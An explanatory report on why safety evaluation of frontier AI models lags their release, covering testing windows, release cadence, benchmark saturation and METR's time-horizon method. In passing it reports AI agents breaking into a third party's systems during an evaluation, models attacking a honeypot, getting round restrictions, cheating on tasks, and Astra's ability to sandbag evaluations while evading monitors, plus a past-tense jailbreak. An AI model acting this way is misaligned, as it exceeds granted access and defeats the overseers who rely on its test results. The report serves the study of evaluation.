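# Why safety evaluation of AI systems lags behind their release

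## What does safety evaluation of an AI system involve, and what does it mean for it to lag?

Safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities, a tendency to misbehave, and weaknesses in the protections around it. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, do most of the testing themselves. Outside evaluators do the rest. They include non-profits, firms, and government bodies, notably the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

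Safety evaluation in its present form is only a few years old. In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the companies that promised the Biden administration they would let internal and external testers attack their models, a practice known as red-teaming. Pillay (2024) reported in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* that the British institute and CAISI's predecessor had begun to test models before release, with companies again taking part voluntarily. In a joint test of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases.

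Companies and governments now base some release decisions partly on such results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped produce. So it matters whether the results arrive in time and whether they mean what people think they mean.

### What evaluators test for

A safety evaluation may test what a model can do (its capability), how it tends to behave (its propensity), or whether its safeguards withstand attacks. OpenAI tested all three before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example of each.

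To measure capability, OpenAI used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write programs that exploit known security flaws. Astra scored 100%. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

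OpenAI designed the propensity test after an accident in which agents working on an earlier cybersecurity evaluation broke into a third party's systems. The company took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added a honeypot, a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned problem. With its production safeguards off, Sol attempted the attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Both models had the skill to try, so the test measured their inclination to attack.

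OpenAI tested safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that asked for forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them and Sol refused 59%.

These questions call for different kinds of evidence. One success proves that a model has a capability, but a hundred failures are only weak evidence that it lacks one, since better elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance), through a better prompt or better tools, might have brought success. Propensity is a matter of frequency, and a model that deletes its user's files once in 100,000 tasks will almost certainly not do so in a test of 500. Safeguards have to hold against the most skilled attacker. Even with a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker needs only one of the prompts in the other 8.5% and can reuse it.

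According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, a developer usually starts by checking whether a model's capabilities cross some threshold of danger. If they do, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This procedure has no separate stage for testing propensity, though OpenAI and Anthropic both do a lot of it.

### One model from training to update

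Developers start testing an AI model during training, on saved copies called checkpoints. Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large amount of data over weeks or months, and continues with post-training, which shapes it into an assistant. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) describes evaluations of several checkpoints, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators want such a version because a model that refuses to discuss a virus, for example, may still be able to give detailed information about it.

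Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, and some were elaborate. In one exercise, each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease, using Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. Outside graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

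Internal deployment, a developer's use of the model in its own work, often begins before public release. Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos 5 under automated monitoring, which found cases where the model got round restrictions to finish a task. It also found at least one "multiagent turf war", in which parallel agents sharing resources used aggressive tactics against one another while solving mathematics problems. Anthropic judged that the model could not replace its researchers mainly because they had used it extensively and it did not seem close. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking" evaluation of the behaviour of Astra and similar models, which now comes before any internal use.

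Outside evaluators do their pre-deployment work in the testing window, the time between their first access to a model and its release. For Mythos 5, they included METR, a non-profit that studies how much work models can do unaided, and UK AISI, which tested the model's hacking ability, safeguards and behaviour. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte took part in the biological red-teaming. Outsiders' access varies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists early checkpoints, versions with and without safeguards, and in some cases the model's written reasoning. When few outsiders would have the infrastructure to repeat an experiment, OpenAI sometimes asks them only to review its methods.

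The developer then decides what the results imply for its assessment of risk. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes that decision. Anthropic released the same model under two names, as Fable 5 for everyone, with extra blocks on biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners, with the relevant blocks lifted. Alongside them it published a system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's safety testing. The card runs to more than 300 pages. Because the developer writes it, it is fair to ask how far a reader can check it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, takes up this question and compares the card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google.

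Within two days, Anthropic had changed the system it tested, altering how Fable's safeguard against building rival frontier models worked and revising the card to match. On 12 June, access to both versions stopped after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with a new system card and new evaluations. This time UK AISI did not get the Mythos version before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute could still find faults afterwards, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

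### Time, coverage and validity

Someone who complains that evaluation lags behind release may mean any of several things, and the remedies differ.

The simplest kind of lag is in time, when a model is released before its testing is finished. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early checkpoint of its predecessor and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, so the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But Anthropic quotes METR as saying that a more confident assessment "would require more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer".

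A lag in coverage means the testing leaves out important risks or versions of the model, even if evaluators complete every planned test. The red-teaming and most of the human trials on biological and chemical weapons used the helpful-only version of Mythos 5, which was an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic expected the final model to have broadly similar dangerous abilities, which seems reasonable, but did not compare the two directly. Anthropic also concedes it has limited visibility into how governments use its models. This makes it harder to test in realistic conditions for behaviour that a third party might have planted by tampering with the training data.

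Testing can also be complete and test for the right things, yet fail to support the conclusion that people draw from it. This is a lag in validity, where the methods are behind even when the work is on schedule. The Frontier Model Forum gives reviewers some examples of this problem to look for. A "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model tries to find a hidden string of text by breaking into a practice system, may measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. A test of knowledge about pathogens may measure the ability to make a weapon or only a good grounding in microbiology.

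An extra month gives evaluators time to finish incomplete tests. It can also improve coverage if evaluators use it to test for the missing risks and the developer provides the missing versions. Validity is harder to improve. Repeating a test reduces random error, roughly with the inverse square root of the number of runs, but doesn't correct a systematic error in what the test measures. If a hacking exercise actually measures puzzle-solving, ten times as many runs will produce a more precise measurement of puzzle-solving.

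In OpenAI's largest test of Astra's behaviour, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. With that many tasks, chance is less of a concern than whether the simulated tasks resemble real work and whether the flags catch what they should. Running more tasks would not settle either question. OpenAI also found that Astra, when pushed to evade the company's monitors, could underperform on evaluations without detection, which is some reason for caution about the flags. OpenAI had instructed the model to do this, so the finding is about ability and doesn't show that Astra hid anything in the simulation.

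METR's difficulty with Mythos 5 was partly a lack of time and partly a lack of validity. More days with the same 38 tasks would probably have changed little, because the tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities. METR needed harder tasks, which somebody has to write. More time improves validity only if evaluators can use it to build a better test, and for that they need to know what a better test would look like.

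### The "evaluation gap"

Bengio and colleagues call much of this the evaluation gap, which they define as the failure of pre-deployment tests to predict reliably how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The same set of tests can err in two directions. In their chapter on capabilities, they object that tests overstate what a model can do. In one study, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In their discussion of risk, they worry that tests may instead miss dangerous capabilities, which then go unnoticed until after release.

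Bengio and colleagues name three main limitations of current testing. One is that many benchmarks (standardised sets of questions or tasks) do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to measure. A model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Experiments have shown that a model can also sandbag, or perform below its real ability during a test. Both are failures of validity. Under the same heading, they include a difficulty that belongs with coverage. To test for some dangerous abilities, an evaluator might have to ask the model to carry out parts of the dangerous activity, such as tasks involved in developing weapons, which is a strong reason to leave a test out.

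Benchmark scores also do not reliably predict how models behave with real users. In one study, researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. In another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Even if the benchmarks accurately measured what they tested, they lacked validity as evidence that a model was fit to advise patients.

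Safety tests are also limited in coverage, because people use general-purpose models in so many ways that no test designer can foresee every failure. Researchers found, for instance, that putting a harmful request into the past tense could be enough to get around a model's safety training. A longer testing period would catch more such failures but might still miss a serious one. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn against treating a test that finds no problems as a sign of low risk, particularly when red-teamers had little access or few resources.

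Bengio and colleagues discuss lack of time separately from the three, as a market failure in which a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to one that does not.

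## How quickly are models released, and how long do testers get?

Developers announce their releases, so anyone can count them. It is harder to establish how long testers get, because developers seldom publish this and outside evaluators often sign confidentiality agreements. Most of what the public knows comes from a few dated reports, a survey of companies, and testers who spoke to journalists anonymously.

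### Release dates

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. Neon scored one point higher on the firm's general index than Gemini 4 Carbon, released three weeks earlier, and cost about 17% less per task. It also replaced another recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, in the Gemini app, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*. An evaluator still working on Argon that week would have been studying a model Google had just removed from the app.

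Anthropic made five main releases in 2025 and 12 in 2026 up to early December, counting models launched on the same day as one release and excluding small models such as Haiku. The average gap between releases fell from 68 days to 25. Most of these dates come from systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, a table that runs to June 2026. After June, Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, made three releases in September, and launched new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

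OpenAI has been steadier. On the same basis, it made six main releases in 2025 (GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2) and six in 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra). The median gap between releases was eight weeks. During 2026 the gaps grew from four weeks between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 to about ten between the two Astra models. These counts exclude small models such as GPT-5.4 mini and nano, which the research group Epoch AI dates to 17 March 2026, 12 days after GPT-5.4.

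Google DeepMind's releases are harder to count than the other two developers', because it often releases previews of a model before the finished version. It made at least six main releases over the two years: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three versions of Gemini 4. The earlier ones came months apart.

Together, the three developers made at least 35 main releases in about 21 months, or one every two to three weeks. For an outside evaluator that tests models from all three, this combined rate matters more than any one developer's. The releases also cluster. S&P Global (2026) described a series of releases in late 2025 in which Anthropic responded to Gemini 3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI responded with GPT-5.2.

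### Testing windows

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, to days for its newest models. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Evaluators sometimes had less than a week, and one called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

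The two figures may not measure the same thing. Six months appears to be the whole testing period for GPT-4, while "days" is how long particular staff and outside groups had with later models. The report is good evidence that testing time fell sharply, but I wouldn't use it to calculate by how much.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, defended the change, saying that automated testing had let the company balance speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The *Financial Times* also found that OpenAI had promised specialised tests for misuse, such as making biological weapons, but had run them only on older, weaker models. These tests involve training a model further to bring out its abilities.

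Axios reported a similar complaint in July 2026, this time about the industry in general. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios named neither these testers nor the developers concerned. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, spoke on the record about short testing windows but gave no figures.

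Firmer numbers come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. It asked developers for the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had received before a release. The answers appear in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and the previous edition. Another source is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects dates from published reports.

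| Model | Time before release | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, spring 2025 | Days, sometimes under a week | Anonymous testers, via City AM |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Company's answer to Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Over 5 weeks | Company's answer to Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 4 weeks from METR's first access | Dates collected by miclchen |
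| GPT-5, August 2025 | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks | Company's answer to Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 1 week for UK AISI | Access date in Future of Life Institute |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks | Company's answer to Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks | Company's answer to Future of Life Institute |
| Unnamed models, July 2026 | Days for some testers | Anonymous testers, via Axios |

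The survey answers and the anonymous testers' accounts can both be true, because a developer that gives one evaluator three weeks and four others three days can truthfully report a maximum of three weeks. The companies also supplied the answers themselves, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not name the evaluators who had Grok 4 for more than five weeks.

The length of GPT-5's testing period, for example, depends on how it is defined. METR got access on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR worked actively for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August. If its access ended around then, OpenAI's answer of two to three weeks is about right, but miclchen found it unclear whether access continued until the release.

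Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure for substantially new systems. Twenty business days is four weeks, so METR's window for GPT-5 just meets the standard if its access lasted until release. The maximum window for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is shorter than that.

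These figures are too few to show a clear trend. OpenAI gave the same answer for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5, while Google's maximum fell from 3–5 weeks to 2–3 weeks. The Chinese company Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release, and the institute found no public mention of such testing for the latest models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

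### Late reports and changed models

Even when evaluators finish their work, the public may not see the results until weeks or months after a model's release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of its reports on individual models. The report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 30 October 2024, more than four months after the model's release and eight days after Anthropic released an upgraded version. The report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 39 days after that model's release.

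METR has since become faster. It published its reports on GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day OpenAI released each model. But the list has no entries between November 2025 and late June 2026, when Anthropic alone made seven main releases. METR does more than the list shows, since it also contributes to developers' system cards, as it did for Mythos 5.

Developers' own reports can be late or missing too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short counterpart to a system card, in April. That month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. *Safety Gap* (gentic.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI also released GPT-5.4 Pro without one in March 2026, and describes a pattern of this with "Pro" models. The article is weak evidence because it is an AI-generated summary of a single post on the forum LessWrong.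 OpenAI did publish a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but a Pro version uses more computing power on each answer, so it may be able to do things the standard version can't.

The model that testers evaluate may also differ from the one released. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as well as the final candidates. The Decoder reported that a former OpenAI employee criticised testing checkpoints as bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models.

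The final version of a model exists only shortly before release, so evaluators who test only that version have little time. Starting with an earlier checkpoint gives them longer, but the remaining training may change something important. A sensible compromise is to run the long tests on the earlier checkpoint and repeat the most important ones on the final model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version.

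Models also change after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company is "continually iterating" on its models and that scores for older ones may differ from those published at launch. By August, OpenAI had updated GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. It published separate evaluations of the new versions, including tests of their biological and cybersecurity abilities. METR's June report describes the earlier version of Sol.

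### An illustrative queue

Frequent releases can create more work than a small number of outside evaluators can do. As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers each release a model every six weeks, and a proper evaluation takes four team-weeks (one team for four weeks, or two teams for two). Each six-week cycle then creates 5 × 4 = 20 team-weeks of work. Two outside teams can do 2 × 6 = 12 team-weeks, or 60% of it.

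The teams could evaluate three models properly and skip two, or give each model 2.4 team-weeks instead of four. If they did every evaluation in full and in order, the backlog would grow by eight team-weeks a cycle. After a year it would be almost 70 team-weeks, and the evaluation of a new model would start about eight months late. Its developer would have released five more by then. To keep up, the evaluators would need four teams, or each developer would have to slow to one release every ten weeks.

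This is optimistic because it assumes the teams can work through all six weeks. If all five developers released at the same time and each allowed two weeks for testing, even four teams could do only eight of the 20 team-weeks before release, or 40%. Real evaluators also specialise. SecureBio tests for biological risks and Irregular for cybersecurity, so a free team at one can't simply take over the other's work.

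In another respect, the example is too pessimistic, because not every release needs a full evaluation. Anthropic (2026) found that Opus 5.5 did not reach its higher risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy, and concluded that the generally weaker Sonnet 5.5 did not either. It tested the biological abilities of Haiku 5.5, a small model, with automated tests only, without the usual work with human experts. If three of the five models in each cycle needed only one team-week, total demand would fall to 11 team-weeks, which two teams could meet.

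The shortcut works as long as a weaker model is weaker at everything that matters. But Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, one part of a biology test. Anthropic was not alarmed, because Haiku struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, though finding that out required running the test.

### Evidence against a simple decline

More outside bodies test models now than in 2023, for which METR's list has a single entry, on GPT-4 and Claude. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI and other outside red-teamers. Meta has changed the most. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Llama 4, but the next edition of its report lists eight organisations that worked on Meta's Muse Spark. Growth has not been steady, since OpenAI had nine outside testers for GPT-5,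 more than it named for GPT-5.5.

Developers also publish more about their models. Of the six Claude models that Anthropic released in 2023, three had no model card and the other three shared one, according to a table on systems-analysis.ru. Every Claude model in that table since February 2025 has a system card, some hundreds of pages long. Longer cards take more time to read. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that system cards were now so frequent that he would concentrate on what had changed.

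Automation can fit a lot of testing into a short window. OpenAI described its testing of GPT-5.6's safeguards as more intensive than for any earlier release. It used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. About 2,000 of these chips could do that in two weeks. Automation speeds up this kind of test, but not a laboratory trial with human participants.

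Staged releases also add some time. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, and made it generally available 13 days later. GPT-6 Astra also went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI has sometimes slowed down for safety. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted a major one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that OpenAI's stricter requirements were slowing releases. By then, the company had also shelved one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The longer gaps between its releases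 in 2026 are consistent with this, but they give outside evaluators more time only if OpenAI also hands over its models earlier.

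## Why do tests stop being informative so soon?

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that their scores no longer show which is better. Saturation used to take years, as with ImageNet, an image-recognition test. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes two much quicker cases. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that people can't answer by searching the web, came out in 2023, and models reached human level within a year. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its questions about fixing faulty laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

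Near-perfect scores are a bigger problem for safety evaluators than for most people who use benchmarks. A company choosing between coding assistants that all score 95% at least knows they are all good. But a safety evaluator wants an upper limit on what a model can do, and a near-perfect score gives only a lower limit.

Tests for dangerous abilities are usually much easier than the dangerous activity itself. For example, helping to make a biological weapon takes a lot of knowledge of biology. If a model fails a biology quiz even though the evaluators made a serious effort to get its best performance, it probably can't help much. If it passes, the evaluators lose that reason to think it safe but learn little about how dangerous it is.

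Scores near the top are also hard to interpret. METR noted in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that the last unsolved tasks in many benchmarks are broken, unfair or mislabelled. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-documented example of a safety test becoming less informative. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world.

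METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. For some tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates. The model then attempts each task six times, with software tools and a limit on how much text it can produce.

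METR next fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Those two figures imply a slope β of about 0.8, so the predicted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On an eight-hour task, about three times its 50% horizon, the model is still predicted to succeed 29% of the time.

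The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and a model usually finishes much faster. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of similar length, and a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

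METR's time horizon estimates rose quickly. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In March, it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

### Too few long tasks

The interval for Mythos Preview is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. Evaluators need plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than a horizon to locate it precisely, including many that the model fails. If the model completes more than half of even the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data and METR has to extrapolate.

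Opus 4.6 was already close to the limit of what METR's test suite could measure. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The confidence interval for the length of task it could complete extended to 60 hours, five times the central estimate.

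A suite with few long tasks gives only a rough estimate of a capable model's time horizon. As a rough illustration, suppose a model completes 60% of the tasks that take eight hours or more. METR's original suite had 14 such tasks, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way. The expanded suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31, which reduces the margin to about 17 points. Because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, even the smaller margin covers a wide range of horizons. With the same slope as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the highest plausible horizon would be about 20 times the lowest with 14 tasks, and about six times with 31. Reducing the ratio to two would take about 200 long tasks. METR calculates its actual intervals by resampling the whole suite, but its interval for Mythos Preview also spans a factor of between six and seven.

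Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview had the same problem. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis on Substack, cites the system card in reporting that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert over 40 hours. With only three tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

This uncertainty affected a safety argument METR had made. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said that the suite was not yet saturated and projected, on deliberately aggressive assumptions, that OpenAI's models would have a horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for a model to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying, such as speeding up AI research more than tenfold. By March 2026, 20 hours was well inside the interval for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so METR's measurement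 could not show that the model was below that level.

METR expected this problem and, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), was already building longer tasks. The expanded suite followed in January, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes it as already "nearly saturated". In May METR added a notice to its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's horizon. It also could not give a meaningful horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because the model cheated.

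In its latest statement on the subject, published on 20 November, METR wrote that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's updated test suite has more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the old ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). According to a report by The Information, cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

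The models still failed some of the new tests. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are some evidence that models can't yet automate AI research, which takes a lot of judgement. They are much weaker evidence that models can't hack, because a program can often check whether an attack worked and a model can keep trying until one works.

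Longer tasks also don't fix uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for errors in those times and for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are therefore better at showing how fast models are improving than whether a particular model has passed a horizon of, say, 20 hours.

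A tenfold increase in the time horizon may not always represent the same improvement, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose more steadily with length, which is somewhat reassuring about the recent part of the trend.

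### The cost of a replacement

An evaluator who starts building a harder test today has to build it for models that don't exist yet. If horizons double every 105 days, close to the recent rate, and a new suite takes six months to build, horizons will grow by a factor of 2^(182/105), or about 3.3, during that time. If the best model's horizon was 16 hours when work began, it would be about 53 hours when the suite was finished. A suite that seemed comfortably difficult when its designers planned it could be nearly saturated by the time it is ready.

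The designers could use longer tasks, but for the suite to stay useful for a year after it is finished, the tasks would need to be about 37 times as long as the horizon at the start, or roughly 590 hours in this example. Timing one expert on such a task would take about 15 weeks of full-time work, which is as long as horizons take to double.

Timing people is also expensive. Lawrence Chan estimates in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) that having two experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million, not counting task design. Only two years earlier, many academics were shocked that GPQA cost about $100,000 in total. At Chan's rate, timing two people on each of 50 590-hour tasks would cost over $18 million. Evaluators can save most of that money by estimating the times, but then they know less about what the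 results mean.

Evaluators also need to keep the answers out of training data. METR uses private tasks, and when it tests an open-source model, it has to find a hosting company that won't keep the data. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the tasks, and METR has found some itself. When it excluded seven faulty tasks, its estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

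A reader of Chan's post suggested testing models on unsolved research problems, which have no answers to leak. Several models could try each new batch at the same time. But after someone publishes a solution, the problem may be useless for testing later models. And if a model fails to solve a problem that no mathematician has solved, evaluators learn little about whether it can do things that people do routinely.

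Making tests more realistic adds work. Most of METR's older tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, while real jobs depend on earlier conversations, other people and unwritten standards. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. Realistic tests may stay difficult for longer, but people have to set them up and grade the results. METR's own researchers graded the test of designing AI evaluations, and theirs is the time METR most needs for building tests.

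In cybersecurity, the test materials themselves are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. EquiStamp would have to buy information about these flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the bidders. A test with 20 of them would cost $1–2 million. The evaluator would also have to choose between reporting the flaws to the software's makers, which would protect users but spoil the test, and keeping them secret, which would leave users exposed. One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet, which would be cheaper but could mean attacking real systems. OpenAI's test with 20 recently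 disclosed flaws in V8 is a reasonable compromise, though it will lose value as newer models learn about those flaws in training.

Experiments on real work avoid some of these problems but have become less informative for other reasons. METR ran randomised trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. In the follow-up study, some developers refused to take part, or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to work without it. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helped most and probably understated its effect. Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on a single task no longer measured their productivity well.

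Chan expects that, if progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

### When developers can't rule out a danger

In the early years of safety testing, developers relied on the argument that a model was safe to release because it couldn't do anything very dangerous. Researchers call this an inability argument. In February 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

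Tests of biological risk stopped being informative within months. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against theft of the model and its use for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had decided that it could no longer clearly rule out the need for these protections, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require them. OpenAI did much the same in July when it released ChatGPT agent, treating it as highly capable in biology without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

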